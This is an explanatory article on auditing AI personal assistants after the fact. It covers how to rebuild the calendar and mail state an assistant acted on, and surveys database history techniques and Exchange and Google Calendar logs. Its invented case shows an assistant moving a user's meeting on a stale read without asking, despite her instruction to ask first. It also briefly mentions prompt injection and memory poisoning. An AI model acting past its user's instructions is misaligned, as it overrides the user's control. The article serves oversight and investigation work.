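# Auditing an AI assistant's past actions: recovering the calendar, mail and other data as they stood when it acted

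## What does it mean to recover the state behind an assistant's action?

An AI assistant is software that uses tools, with some independence, to read and change a person's or an organisation's data. It may look up a calendar, answer mail, edit files or pay a bill. The data keeps changing, because colleagues, other programs and the assistant itself all write to the same accounts. An auditor (anyone who checks an assistant's action after the fact) who opens the calendar a week later will find it different from the one the assistant used. The auditor has to rebuild the earlier situation from whatever records survive and judge the action against that.

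### How an assistant reads and changes data

The assistant is built around a language *model*, a program that takes in text and produces text. A model cannot open a calendar by itself. It also carries nothing over from one run to the next, so everything it needs must be supplied as input each time. This input, called the *context*, consists of the instructions, the conversation so far, any retrieved data and the results of earlier steps. Ordinary software around the model, called the *harness*, assembles the context, carries out the model's requests and keeps the records. The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026) describes one such system, Google's personal agent, which consists of a model, Gemini 3.5, and a harness, Antigravity.

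To read or change outside data, the model produces a *tool call*, a structured request such as "list Thursday's events" or "move this event to 16:00". The harness passes the request to the calendar service, adds the reply to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces an answer instead of another request.

The model therefore works from the text of a reply, not the calendar itself, and that text shows the calendar as it stood when the call was made. Some of the text in the context may also be removed later, because a model can take in only so much at once. Since November 2025, Anthropic's Claude apps have summarised earlier messages when a chat nears the limit (*Release notes*, 2026), a process called *compaction*. The model then sees the summary in place of those messages and can no longer see anything the summary left out.

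The products of 2026 show how much data this cycle can now reach. Google announced Gemini Spark on 19 May and renamed it Task in October, according to the notes page *Gemini Spark* (2026). Meta released Muse on 8 September, OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September, and Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. All four are always-on personal agents that run in the provider's cloud and keep working while the user's laptop is shut. The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* lists email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and the smart home among the kinds of app Muse can use. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that Dots can interact with more than 4,000 apps, and CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports that Duet has over 6,000 connectors, including Gmail and Slack.

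These agents routinely handle calendars. Duet and Dots schedule meetings, and Spark answers invitations and reschedules events. They differ in when they stop to ask the user. Spark asks for review before it changes data. Duet asks before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes information, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees’ AI Agents* (2026). That list does not include moving a meeting. Dots come with built-in rules about which actions need approval, and users can add their own.

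*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such systems, defines them by persistence. An agent can be idle most of the day and still be always-on if its current actions depend on state it gathered earlier, such as preferences, open commitments, permissions and lessons from past tasks. This gives an auditor much more to search than the single episode left by an agent that resets after each task, because an action in March may depend on a sentence from February.

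### Ana's budget review

An invented case shows why the search is harder than it looks. Ana has an assistant that can read and change her work calendar. On Friday 20 February 2026, she tells it to ask her before moving her budget review. The remaining events happen within 75 seconds on Monday 2 March, by the calendar service's clock.

| Time | Event | What the calendar held | What the assistant had received |
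|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:45 | The assistant reads Ana's Thursday | Budget review Thu 14:00–15:00; client call Thu 14:30–15:30 | The same |
| 09:01:30 | An update from the client's organiser moves the call | Budget review Thu 14:00–15:00; client call Fri 10:00 | Budget review Thu 14:00–15:00; client call Thu 14:30–15:30 |
| 09:02:00 | The assistant moves the budget review | Just before: as at 09:01:30. Just after: budget review Thu 16:00; client call Fri 10:00 | When it decided: still the reply from 09:00:45 |

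A week later, on 9 March, an auditor opens the calendar. The budget review is at 16:00 on Thursday, the client call is at 10:00 on Friday, and the old slot at 14:00 is empty. No events clash. The assistant seems to have moved a meeting for no reason, and the auditor would probably guess that the model made up a conflict.

A more careful auditor would request the calendar from the service as it stood at 09:02:00, immediately before the move. If the service can supply it, the budget review is at 14:00 on Thursday and the call is already on Friday, so again there is no clash. The record is accurate, but it makes the wrong conclusion seem better supported.

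The reply that the assistant received at 09:00:45 explains the move. In that reply, the two meetings overlap by half an hour, from 14:30 to 15:00, but the conflict had ceased to exist 30 seconds before the assistant acted. This is a *stale read*: a decision based on a copy after the original has changed. An auditor who saw only the reply would call the move justified and never learn that the conflict had gone. The auditor needs both the service's version and the assistant's version to find the fault in the timing.

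Seventy-five seconds is a short delay for this kind of product. Duet can check a user's accounts every few hours, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*, so whatever it carries over from one check to the next may be hours out of date. Failures can make the delay longer. The Straits Times, citing internal posts, reported that a Meta employee testing Muse before its release asked it to watch for tickets that sell out quickly and found that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes.

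The assistant's second fault in Ana's case, unrelated to timing, was that it didn't ask her as she had instructed. Even if the client had never moved the call, so that the clash was real and 16:00 was a sensible choice, the assistant would still have broken her instruction. Asking at 09:02:00 would probably have exposed the stale read too, since Ana might well have replied that the call was now on Friday. No version of the calendar can show why the assistant didn't ask. The instruction was ten days old and may have dropped out of the context, or it may have been there and the model failed to follow it.

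### Four things an auditor may need

*Stored state* is what a service held at a given moment. For Ana, this is the calendar immediately before 09:02:00, and whether anyone can still recover it depends on whether the service keeps old versions. "The calendar at 09:02:00" could mean the state before or after the assistant's change, but only the earlier state is relevant to judging whether the change was right.

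*Observed state* is what the assistant had received from the service when it decided. It can be older than the stored state, as it was here, and it can also cover less. Ana's assistant asked for Thursday only, so it would not have seen an empty Wednesday afternoon even if the reply had been fully up to date. The calendar service may have a record of the read, but whoever runs the harness has the text that reached the model.

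The providers' promises each come close to this in a different way. Meta (2026) promises Muse's users a "complete audit trail" of past and planned actions. An auditor of Ana's case would also want the reply from 09:00:45 word for word. *Gemini Spark* describes a panel that lists the files Google's agent read or updated. This is closer to what the auditor needs, but a file's name doesn't show what the file contained on the day.

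The state also includes the *instructions and permissions in force* when the assistant acted. Instructions express what the user wanted, and permissions fix what the assistant was able or allowed to do. Both change over time, and people misremember both. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes how Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber, asked Muse to sell some items and then accused it of giving out his home address without permission. Robb had ticked "allow always" instead of "allow one time", and the message template included the pickup address. He had expected Muse to check with him again before sending it. The agent had done what the setting allowed, and Robb had not understood the setting, but someone who saw only the messages would think the agent had acted without permission.

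The same article describes an unresolved dispute. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., found that Muse could read all his text messages, although he was sure he had denied it access. A Meta executive replied that message syncing is opt-in, implying that Aten had switched it on. A dated record of the setting and who changed it would quickly settle such a dispute, which otherwise rests on a person's memory and a company's account of how its product works.

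Permissions can also rule explanations out. Anthropic's help page for its Outlook add-in lists the rights an administrator must grant before Claude can work across a user's inbox, including a read-only right to calendars. A separate connector to Microsoft 365 gained tools for managing calendar events in July 2026, but an administrator must consent to a wider set of rights and enable them. If an organisation uses both, an auditor who finds a moved meeting would want to know which rights were in force when it was moved. If only the read-only right was, the add-in did not move the meeting, and the auditor can look for another program or a person who did.

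The last of the four is the *change made*: which item changed, from what value to what value, when, and by whom. In Ana's case, the start of the budget review moved from Thursday 14:00 to Thursday 16:00. It can be hard to tell who made a change, since an assistant usually acts through its user's account and the service may put Ana's name on the edit. Arnold & Porter make a related point about mail. When an agent sends one work message and one personal message, each goes into the sent folder of its own account, but the record that one agent sent both is kept with the agent.

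These four pieces are rarely stored together. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's outside commitments must remain traceable to the internal state that authorised them. For Ana, that would mean linking the edit at 09:02:00 to the reply from 09:00:45 and to the sentence of 20 February, and each of the three may be in a different system.

### Knowing a past state and restoring it

In an audit, recovering a past state means finding out what it was, while restoring it means making the live data match it again. Either can be done without the other. Ana could notice the move at 09:05 on Monday and drag the meeting back to 14:00 without learning why it had moved. By 9 March the meeting is over and there is nothing left to repair, but an auditor would still need to find out why it moved.

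Restoring data, unlike knowing what it was, also requires deciding how much to put back. If someone returned Ana's whole calendar to its state at 09:00:45, the client call would reappear on Thursday, because the restoration would undo the organiser's legitimate update along with the assistant's mistake. The right repair changes only one event and requires only that event's *before-image*, the value it had immediately before the change. Some effects cannot be repaired. The buyers who received Robb's address have already read it, even if he changes the permission now.

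Ding and colleagues assess a piece of an agent's state partly by its recoverability, meaning whether derived state and the decisions it affected can be rolled back. This is recovery in the sense of restoring the state. They call rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of such state, and across the 435 works they coded, they found more research on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it. Finding out what the state was is a more modest aim and often a more attainable one, since it requires only that a record survive. It should also come first, because restoring state edits the live data, and an auditor who does that before taking a copy has altered the evidence.

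### Who needs the answer

Ana wants to know whether she can keep trusting the assistant with her calendar. The two faults matter more for that decision than the 75 seconds, and the ignored instruction probably matters most because it is the fault she tried to prevent.

When an assistant moves a meeting without asking, its developer needs to know which part to fix, but different faults look the same from outside. If the assistant relied on a stale read, it should read the calendar again just before making any change. If an instruction was lost in compaction, the fault is in the harness, while an instruction that was in the context but had no effect suggests a fault in the model.

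A security investigator has to consider that someone else may have caused the action. Google warns users of its agent about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text in a website, email or document so that the model treats it as an instruction. Ding and colleagues add that a poisoned memory, written during one ordinary interaction, can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. In a case like Ana's, the investigator would want the full text of what the assistant read, including event descriptions, and the origin of anything it had remembered, as well as the meeting times.

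When an employee's personal agent sends business mail from a work account, the evidence is split between the employer and an AI provider the employer may have no contract with. The employer has the mail, but Arnold & Porter point out that the agent's instructions, drafts, memory and approval logs sit in the employee's account with the provider. If Ana's case followed this pattern, her employer could obtain the stored state and the change, but would have to ask Ana or her provider for the rest.

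Courts, by contrast, look in the same records for what a person knew, what they authorised, and when. Each approval that Duet requests leaves a record of what the user was told and what they agreed to. American courts already treat logs of AI conversations as possible evidence. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Arnold & Porter expect the history of a personal agent to be richer evidence than a chat log, because it puts a person's mail, calendar and instructions together in sequence. In a dispute over Ana's budget review, the most telling evidence might be that the log contains no request for approval between 09:00:45 and 09:02:00. That would be evidence only if the log would have recorded such a request had the assistant made one.

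## How can a database show what it held at an earlier moment?

A calendar service keeps its events in a database, typically with one row for each event. When the client's organiser moved the call at 09:01:30, the service wrote Friday 10:00 over Thursday 14:30 in the call's row. From then on the table held only the new time, so an auditor could not recover the old one by querying the table on 9 March, or even one second after the change.

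Jim Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traces this habit of overwriting to the arrival of disks. Bookkeepers correct a mistake by adding a compensating entry and never alter the original, so the books hold the whole history of the business. The first business computers followed the same rule, partly because cards and tape made it easy. Each run read the old master file and the day's activity and wrote a new master, leaving the old one intact. Disks let a program change one part of a file without rewriting the rest, which was faster, and most designers gave up the history for that speed.

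When a database overwrites a value, the old value usually remains stored elsewhere for a while. A database groups changes into *transactions*, which must take effect completely or not at all, so it must be able to undo one that fails halfway. Many databases therefore keep a *transaction log*. In Gray's version, each log record gives the transaction, the time, the operation, the object, the old value and the new value. Gray points out that because every record has a time, the log is already a history of the database.

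These logs have two limits for an auditor. Operators keep them mainly for crash recovery and often delete or reuse them soon afterwards. The logs also don't record reads, because a read changes nothing that would need undoing. The log would show the organiser's update at 09:01:30 and the assistant's edit at 09:02:00, but not the assistant's read at 09:00:45. To show its past data reliably, a service has to keep that data on purpose, and there are five main ways to do that.

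### Periodic snapshots

The simplest method is to copy the whole database at fixed times. To see what the database held at a given moment, the auditor opens the last copy made before then.

Suppose Ana's calendar service takes a snapshot every ten minutes. The 09:00:00 copy has the budget review on Thursday at 14:00 and the client call on Thursday at 14:30. The 09:10:00 copy has the review on Thursday at 16:00 and the call on Friday at 10:00. Both meetings have moved, but the copies don't show which moved first. The order matters because the assistant was resolving a real clash only if it moved the review before the call moved. In fact, the call moved first, so the clash had already gone. Snapshots can also miss a change altogether. If Ana had noticed the move and dragged the review back to 14:00 at 09:05, both copies would show it at 14:00, with no sign that it had moved.

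More frequent copies narrow the gap, but every full backup is another copy of the database, operators generally need a second copy of the backup for safety, and making a backup can slow users down (Talius, Dhamankar and colleagues at Microsoft, 2012, *Transaction Log Based Application Error Recovery and Point In-Time Query*).

### A list of events, replayed from a start state

*Event sourcing* keeps the changes instead of the states. Martin Fowler (2005), in *Event Sourcing*, describes software in which every change to the data begins as an event, and the system stores all events in the order in which it applied them. The state at any time *t* is then the start state with every event up to *t* applied in order:

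S(t) = eₖ( … e₂( e₁( S₀ ) ) … )

Here S₀ is the start state and e₁ to eₖ are the events up to and including time *t*. For Ana's Monday, take the calendar at midnight as S₀, with the review on Thursday at 14:00 and the call on Thursday at 14:30. Two events follow:

- e₁, at 09:01:30: set the client call to Friday 10:00.
- e₂, at 09:02:00: set the budget review to Thursday 16:00.

At 09:00:45 neither event has happened, so the state is S₀ and the meetings overlap. Just before 09:02:00 only e₁ has happened, and the meetings no longer overlap. The list preserves the order of events, which the ten-minute snapshots lost.

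Replaying the whole list becomes slow as it grows, so most systems combine the list with snapshots. Fowler's example is a program that starts each day from an overnight snapshot and, if it crashes, replays only the events since then. *ChronoMem* (2026) applies the same pattern to an AI agent's long-term memory, with an append-only log of memory writes and numbered snapshots. A user can ask in ordinary language to restore an earlier version. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes building the whole agent around its event log. That system has no snapshots yet, and it replays a run of a million events in full.

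The formula works only if the list is complete. In Fowler's design, every change must happen through an event, so a technician who edits the database directly leaves the list incomplete. Events can also depend on outside data. If a program looked up an exchange rate on 5 December and someone replays the event on 20 December, the replay needs the rate from the 5th. If the outside system cannot supply old values, Fowler's remedy is to store the reply to every outside query and use it during replay. *The Log is the Agent* applies the same method to an agent's tools.

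Replaying logged events can also produce the wrong state if the software has changed since they were recorded. Suppose a calendar logs the request "book the next free hour" but not the hour it chose. If an update later changes whether tentative appointments count as busy, a replay can put the meeting at a time it never had. Fowler sees an advantage in reprocessing old events after a bug fix, because this produces the state as it should have been. But an auditor needs the state as it was, including the bug's effects, which requires either the old software or a log of results as well as requests.

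*Genie* (2018) describes how engineers on Bing's advertising system keep old logic in the software so that they can replay past logs and estimate what different settings would have done. They put each change behind a new switch and never edit existing logic in place. The simulator then runs each log with the switches that belong to it. The engineers still expect that major version changes may eventually make old logs impossible to replay. *The Log is the Agent* reports similar work when developers change the format of an event, because events already on disk keep the old format and someone has to write and maintain tools to convert them.

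### Working backwards from the present

If an auditor has today's data and a log but no snapshot from before the change, they have to run the log in reverse. This requires each entry to contain more information than running the log forward does.

On 9 March the calendar shows the review on Thursday at 16:00. Suppose the log holds only new values, as e₁ and e₂ do above. To undo e₂, the auditor needs the review's previous time, which an earlier log entry for the same meeting would provide. But if Ana created the review in December and the service began logging in January, no such entry exists, and the previous time, 14:00, is in neither the log nor the calendar. The auditor can still use the same log to work forwards from the midnight snapshot, because the snapshot contains the 14:00 start time.

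To undo a change, the entry must include the old value, or before-image, as in "budget review moved from Thursday 14:00 to Thursday 16:00". In Fowler's bank account example, "add $10" can be reversed by subtracting $10, but "set the balance to $110" can be reversed only with the old balance. Deletions are the worst case, since the entry "deleted event 417" records nothing about the event except its number.

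Talius and colleagues built a working prototype of the backward method inside Microsoft's SQL Server. A database stores its rows in fixed-size blocks called *pages*. Each page holds the number of the log record for its latest change, and each log record holds the number of the previous record for the same page. To show a page as it stood earlier, the system reads the current page and follows these links back through the log, undoing each change until it reaches the chosen time. It does this only for the pages a query touches, so looking up one meeting doesn't require rewinding everyone's calendar.

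Even a log designed for undoing changes can lack some of the old values needed to reconstruct an earlier state. In one case, when the database freed a page and later reused it, the log record for the reuse started a new chain, and the old content was lost. The fix was to add a record that saves the old content just before the reuse. Old values also had to be added to the records that the database writes when it cancels a transaction or moves rows between pages.

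Their test used a database that started at 40 GB, under a workload that produced about 100 GB of log in 50 minutes. On solid-state drives, a query about the past took between 5 and 18 seconds, while the conventional method, which restores a full backup and rolls it forward, took between 12 and 26 minutes. On ordinary disks, the query took 34 to 300 seconds and the conventional method about 44 minutes. The advantage shrinks as the query looks further back, because more changes to each page have to be undone. For a large amount of data or a long stretch of changes, restoring the backup eventually becomes faster. The queries also slowed the live workload, which fell from 270,000 transactions a minute to 180,000 when the team ran them in a loop.

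The method can recover data only from the period for which the operator keeps the log. Talius and colleagues use 24 hours as their example setting. With that setting, the records of Ana's Monday morning would have been gone by Tuesday morning, six days before the auditor looked.

### Copy-on-write versions

Copy-on-write lets a database keep a snapshot without copying all its data. When an operator takes such a snapshot in SQL Server, the database copies no data pages at first. Before a page changes for the first time after that, the database saves the original page to a side file. Later changes to the same page need no further copy. A reader of the snapshot gets the saved page if there is one and otherwise the live page, which has not changed since the snapshot was taken.

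Suppose the service takes a copy-on-write snapshot at 09:00:00 and both of Ana's meetings are on one page. When the organiser's update arrives at 09:01:30, the database first saves the old version of that page, with the review at 14:00 and the call at 14:30 on Thursday. It saves nothing when the assistant makes its edit at 09:02:00, because the snapshot already has its version of the page. The calendar as it stood in the 30 seconds between the two changes is therefore in neither the snapshot nor the live data. The snapshot takes less space than a full copy made at 09:00:00, but it too preserves only the data as it stood at that time.

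Someone also has to take the snapshot in advance. That is easy for a report that runs every night, but Talius and colleagues object that nobody knows beforehand when a user will make a mistake. The same is true of an assistant's mistakes. A system can avoid the problem by keeping a new version at every change, but storage then grows with the number of changes.

Recent databases extend the idea to *branches*, which *BranchBench* (2026) defines as named, isolated states that a user can change independently and that share as much unchanged data as possible with their parents. An auditor could open a branch from an old state and experiment on it without touching the live calendar. However, sharing data can slow reads. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that in systems designed for quick branching, reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower, depending on how many branches existed and how many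 programs used them at once. Systems designed for fast queries took 25 to 1,500 times longer to create a branch. These delays matter most for agents that try out hundreds or thousands of short-lived states. An auditor needs only one or two branches and can wait for them, so it matters more whether the database still holds the old state.

### Rows that carry start and end times

The fifth method keeps every version of a row in the database and marks each with the period when it was current. Calendars need some care because they involve two kinds of time. *Valid time* is when something is true in the world, which for a meeting is when it takes place. *Transaction time* is when the database recorded it. A table that keeps both is *bitemporal*.

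Suppose the original invitation to the client call reached Ana's calendar on 25 February. The call then has two rows:

| Event | Takes place (valid time) | Recorded from (transaction time) | Recorded until (transaction time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client call | Thu 5 March, 14:30–15:30 | Wed 25 Feb, 11:20:00 | Mon 2 March, 09:01:30 |
| Client call | Fri 6 March, 10:00–11:00 | Mon 2 March, 09:01:30 | Still current |

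When the organiser moved the call, the database set the first row's "recorded until" time and added the second row, without erasing anything. A query as of time *t* returns the rows whose "recorded from" is at or before *t* and whose "recorded until" is later than *t*. A query as of 09:00:45 therefore returns the first row, with the call on Thursday, and a query as of 09:02:00 returns the second, with the call on Friday.

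Valid time alone would not help the auditor. Someone who asks on 9 March what was in the calendar for Thursday 5 March sees the review at 16:00 and no call. The auditor needs to use both kinds of time and ask what the calendar showed for Thursday as of 09:00:45 on Monday 2 March. Valid time can also be earlier than transaction time. If Ana edits the entry on 9 March to note that the review overran, the valid time is 5 March and the transaction time is 9 March.

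The 2011 edition of the standard for SQL, the main language for querying databases, includes both. It uses the term *application time* for valid time and *system time* for transaction time. A table for Ana's meetings could look like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE meeting (
  id         INTEGER NOT NULL PRIMARY KEY,
  title      VARCHAR(100),
  starts     TIMESTAMP NOT NULL,
  ends       TIMESTAMP NOT NULL,
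  row_from   TIMESTAMP(12) GENERATED ALWAYS AS ROW START,
  row_until  TIMESTAMP(12) GENERATED ALWAYS AS ROW END,
  PERIOD FOR takes_place (starts, ends),
  PERIOD FOR SYSTEM_TIME (row_from, row_until)
) WITH SYSTEM VERSIONING;
```

Ordinary programs update the table as usual, and the database fills in the last two columns itself. The auditor adds one clause to an ordinary query:

```sql
SELECT title, starts, ends
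FROM meeting FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF TIMESTAMP '2026-03-02 09:00:45'
WHERE title = 'Client call';
```

The review's old row ends and its new row begins at 09:02:00, so a query as of that time returns the new row, in which the assistant has already moved the review to 16:00. The auditor needs the before-image, which is the row that ended at 09:02:00.

The recorded times can also mislead. According to Microsoft's *Temporal tables*, SQL Server stamps a new row with its transaction's start time. Other users normally see the change only when the transaction finishes. Suppose the organiser's update began at 09:00:44 and finished at 09:00:46. The assistant, reading at 09:00:45, would have seen the call on Thursday, but a later query as of 09:00:45 would return Friday, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the assistant had misread the calendar. Most transactions are far shorter than two seconds,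 so this should be rare, but an auditor would need to rule it out when the times are close. A smaller problem is that Microsoft's example names the transaction-time columns ValidFrom and ValidTo, which could be mistaken for valid time.

PostgreSQL, one of the most widely used databases, has no built-in transaction-time history, according to *PostgreSQL as a temporal database*, a guide from the database company Xata. Version 18 added rules for valid time, such as a ban on overlapping periods. For transaction time, developers still use extensions, separate audit tables or *triggers*, which are small programs that run whenever a row changes. These methods record history only for the tables on which someone has set them up.

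### How the methods compare

| Method | Storage | Recovering an old state | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full snapshots | A whole copy each time | Quick if the copy is online, slow from a backup | Changes between copies, and their order |
| Event list | Grows with every change | Slow from a distant start, faster from a nearby snapshot | Changes that bypassed the list; effects of old software and outside data |
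| Log with before-images | As for events, plus old values | Quick for a few items in the recent past | Anything older than the log |
| Copy-on-write snapshots | Only what has changed since | Quick | The same as full snapshots |
| Rows with start and end times | One row per version | One query | Tables without versioning; tables that someone has deleted |

In Ana's case, either versioned rows or a log with before-images would be enough, provided the service kept them until 9 March, because both record the order of the two changes and the review's old time. Snapshots taken every ten minutes would not answer the main question. Even if a commercial calendar's database could provide any of this, the service may not offer it to outsiders.

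Versioned rows are particularly vulnerable to table deletion, because a history stored inside a table can disappear with it. Talius and colleagues give the example of a multi-version B-tree, an index structure that stores old versions alongside current ones, so deleting the structure also deletes its history. Their own method avoids this because SQL Server keeps its *schema*, the definition of its tables and columns, in ordinary pages, which the log can rewind like any others. A user who has lost a table picks an approximate time, checks whether the table existed then, and tries earlier times if it did not. Once the user finds the table, they copy its rows back into the live database. An event list survives the deletion of a table, but the schema changes over time, and whoever replays the list needs the old schema to interpret the events.

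### Brown and Patterson's undoable mail store

In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) describe a mail server they built that could return to any recent moment, an early system close to what an auditor of an assistant needs. They designed it for the people who run mail servers. An operator might, for example, set up a spam filter wrongly and find out hours later that it had been discarding real messages. The operator could then rewind the whole server to a point before the mistake, fix the filter, and replay everything that users and senders had done since.

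Brown and Patterson left the server almost unmodified and put a *proxy* in front of it, a program through which all mail traffic had to pass. The proxy turned each request, such as delivering, fetching or copying a message, into one of 13 kinds of record, which they called verbs. A verb recorded what the user had asked for rather than what the server did, because the server might be faulty. A storage system underneath the server took snapshots. A third program kept the verbs in an append-only log and coordinated the proxy and the storage system.

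To be replayed correctly, a logged request had to identify its message permanently. The mail protocol can identify a message by its position in a folder, but positions change as messages arrive or leave, so replaying "delete message 3" could delete the wrong message. Brown and Patterson gave every message a permanent identifier, hidden in its header, and translated each request to use it. A log of calendar edits that referred to "the second event on Thursday" would have the same problem.

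The storage system could hold only 31 snapshots. Up to 20 were from the past day and the rest were spaced further apart, so together they covered up to a month. To recover the data as it stood at an exact moment, the system restored the nearest earlier snapshot and replayed the log from there to that moment. With fewer snapshots, it had to replay more of the log, which made recovery slower but no less exact.

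They measured the costs with a standard mail benchmark that simulated 10,000 users at peak load for 30 minutes:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Added delay per session | 62 ms for an empty delivery session; 484 ms for the median reading session |
| Log size | An estimated 0.45 GB per 1,000 users per day |
| Rewinding the server | 590 seconds, or 8 seconds by a method that destroyed all later snapshots |
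| Replaying the log | About 8.8 verbs per second |

The log size is an estimate that excludes garbage a bug wrote to the real log. It also assumes that every half hour was as busy as the peak one, so the true figure was probably lower. Even at the estimated size, a 120 GB disk could hold three weeks of history for all 10,000 users. Copies of incoming mail made up 71% of the log. The weak point was replay, which ran at 8.8 verbs per second, only 1.3 times the rate of the original peak traffic. A full day at that load would take more than 18 hours to replay.

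As an audit tool, the system would have had gaps that mattered less for repair. It left out requests that failed while the user was waiting, on the assumption that the user had already seen the failure and done something else. An auditor might want to know that an assistant had tried to delete a message and been refused. It also left out administrative changes, such as new accounts and settings, which did not pass through the proxy. Since replay was meant to produce the right result on a repaired server, the outcome could differ from what users had seen, so an auditor would have to replay on the unrepaired software.

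Unlike an ordinary transaction log, the system's log kept a trace of what users had read. For most verbs that returned data, it stored a *hash* of the reply, a short fingerprint computed from its text. After a replay, the system compared hashes to find out whether a user would now see something different. If so, later actions might no longer make sense, since someone may have deleted a message because of what it contained. The system could not tell which actions depended on which reads, so it treated any later action that might conflict as suspect. It typically cancelled a deletion or an overwrite and left the user to decide again.

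The assistant's move of Ana's budget review is an action of this kind, because it depended on a read that was out of date by the time it acted. If the service had kept only a hash of its 09:00:45 reply, the auditor could not recover the reply from it, but could rebuild Ana's Thursday as of that time, put it in the service's reply format, and check whether the hashes matched. A match would be strong evidence that the assistant had received the two overlapping meetings. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, since a single extra space is enough to cause one.

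## Which past versions do Exchange and Google Calendar keep?

Neither Microsoft Exchange, the mail and calendar system behind Outlook, nor Google Calendar lets users open a whole calendar as it stood at an exact time in the past. But both keep records that an organisation's administrator can search. Exchange saves copies of meetings as they change, while Google keeps a list of the changes.

### Exchange's copies of changed meetings

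Microsoft added calendar version logging to Exchange 2010 to help administrators trace and repair calendar faults. *Holy COW! Changes to Recoverable Items versioning in Exchange 2010 SP2 RU3* (Smith, 2012) describes the original design. Each time a calendar item changed, Exchange used copy-on-write to save a copy in the Recoverable Items folder, a hidden part of the mailbox that also holds deleted mail. Administrators could read these copies to find out which program had damaged a meeting. Unless the mailbox had extra protection, such as a legal hold, Exchange removed the body text and some attachments from each copy and kept the rest for 120 days.

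Exchange could also stop calendar logging altogether. Outlook saves an open appointment every three minutes, and a fault made Exchange store new copies each time, with more for each attachment, so some customers ended up with thousands of copies. Microsoft fixed the fault and also made Exchange stop calendar logging for any mailbox whose Recoverable Items folder had passed a warning level (20 GB by default). Exchange recorded the stop only in a server log, where the calendar's owner would not see it.

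Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud-hosted version of Exchange, saves calendar changes in a Calendar Logging subfolder of Recoverable Items, according to Microsoft. It keeps calendar items there for 120 days, compared with 14 days for most other items. If Recoverable Items reaches its warning level sooner, Exchange deletes the oldest items first, so an auditor may find less than 120 days of history. *Working with Calendar Logging in Exchange Online* (Chauhan, 2019) gives calendar logging a quota of 6 GB. If that quota is separate and still applies, a large volume of deleted mail would not displace the calendar copies, but Microsoft's description of Recoverable Items doesn't mention a separate quota.

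It is also unclear whether each copy now shows the meeting before or after the change. The 2012 design kept the earlier version, but Microsoft now says only that the subfolder "contains calendar changes that occur within a mailbox". If each copy still shows the meeting before the change, the one from 09:02:00 gives the budget review's old time. Otherwise the auditor has to find that time in the copy from the review's previous change, which could be much older. An administrator can find out which version is kept in a few minutes by creating a test meeting, moving it, and checking which start time the log gives for the move.

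Exchange keeps a clearer record when a mailbox is on *legal hold*, an instruction to preserve data for a lawsuit or investigation. It then saves a copy of an item in a subfolder called Versions before writing each change. For calendar items, almost any change to a visible property triggers a copy, but attendees' replies to an invitation do not. A Microsoft 365 retention policy can also make Exchange save copies in Versions.

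A hold does not create copies of earlier changes. If Ana's employer places one on 9 March, the Versions subfolder will contain nothing from 2 March. The hold may not save the existing calendar log either, because Calendar Logging is not one of the three subfolders that Microsoft says Exchange stops clearing during a hold. The employer should export the log straight away. Exchange deletes the copies in Versions when the hold ends.

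Administrators read the calendar log with the command Get-CalendarDiagnosticObjects. The command that Smith named in 2012 now works only on servers that organisations run themselves, according to Microsoft's *Get-CalendarDiagnosticLog*. Each record in the current log shows the action, when the item was last modified, and which account and program made the change, according to Microsoft's *Get-CalendarDiagnosticObjects*. It also shows the meeting's start time, which administrators can use to tell apart meetings with the same title, according to Microsoft's *Get the ID of a meeting*. Administrators can request other properties, such as the end time and attendee list. One search returns at most 1,000 records.

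Microsoft's *Get calendar diagnostic logs for Exchange Online mailboxes* recommends a script that turns these records into a timeline. The administrator first runs it with one person's address and the meeting's title to find the meeting's permanent ID. They then run it again with that ID and the addresses of the organiser, delegates and attendees, to produce a spreadsheet with a separate timeline for each person. If Ana's colleagues were invited to the budget review, their timelines could confirm hers or fill a gap in it. Her administrator could not check the client call against the organiser's timeline, because the organiser's mailbox belongs to another company.

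### Google's list of changes

Google Calendar's log records who changed an event, which event it was, when they changed it and what kind of change they made. The kinds listed in Google's *Calendar log events* include creating or deleting an event and changing its title, description, location, duration or guests. The log has a field called "New value", but its only field for an old value holds an event's previous title. If the assistant had renamed the budget review and moved it, the log would show the old and new titles but would have no field for its old time.

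Google logs attachments more fully. It records a snapshot of all the attachments on an event when someone creates or deletes the event or changes its attachments. An auditor can compare two snapshots to see which attachment someone added or removed.

Programs can fetch the log through a reporting interface, but this doesn't supply the missing times. According to Google's *Calendar Audit Activity Events*, the entry for a changed start time has only one start time and one end time, presumably the new ones. The times are also in an unusual format. If Ana's calendar is on UTC, the entry for the assistant's edit gives the start as 63,908,409,600 seconds. In the count that most computers use, that number is a date in the year 3995, so the auditor has to subtract 62,135,683,200 to get the correct time, 16:00 on Thursday 5 March.

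The log records only new values, so the old time has to come from an earlier entry about the same event. That entry doesn't have to be a move, because the entries for creating an event, adding a guest, changing a title and recording a guest's reply all include the event's start and end times. For example, if a colleague accepted the budget review on 24 February, that entry should show Thursday at 14:00. Deletion entries also include the times, so an assistant that "moves" a meeting by deleting it and creating a new one would leave better evidence of the old time than one that edits the event.

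Entries usually appear within half an hour. Elsewhere, Google gives a range of tens of minutes to a couple of hours for calendar events and warns that in rare cases an event may never appear. Google keeps the entries for six months, including those that programs fetch through the reporting interface. Administrators cannot delete them or extend the period, so an organisation that needs them for longer has to export them.

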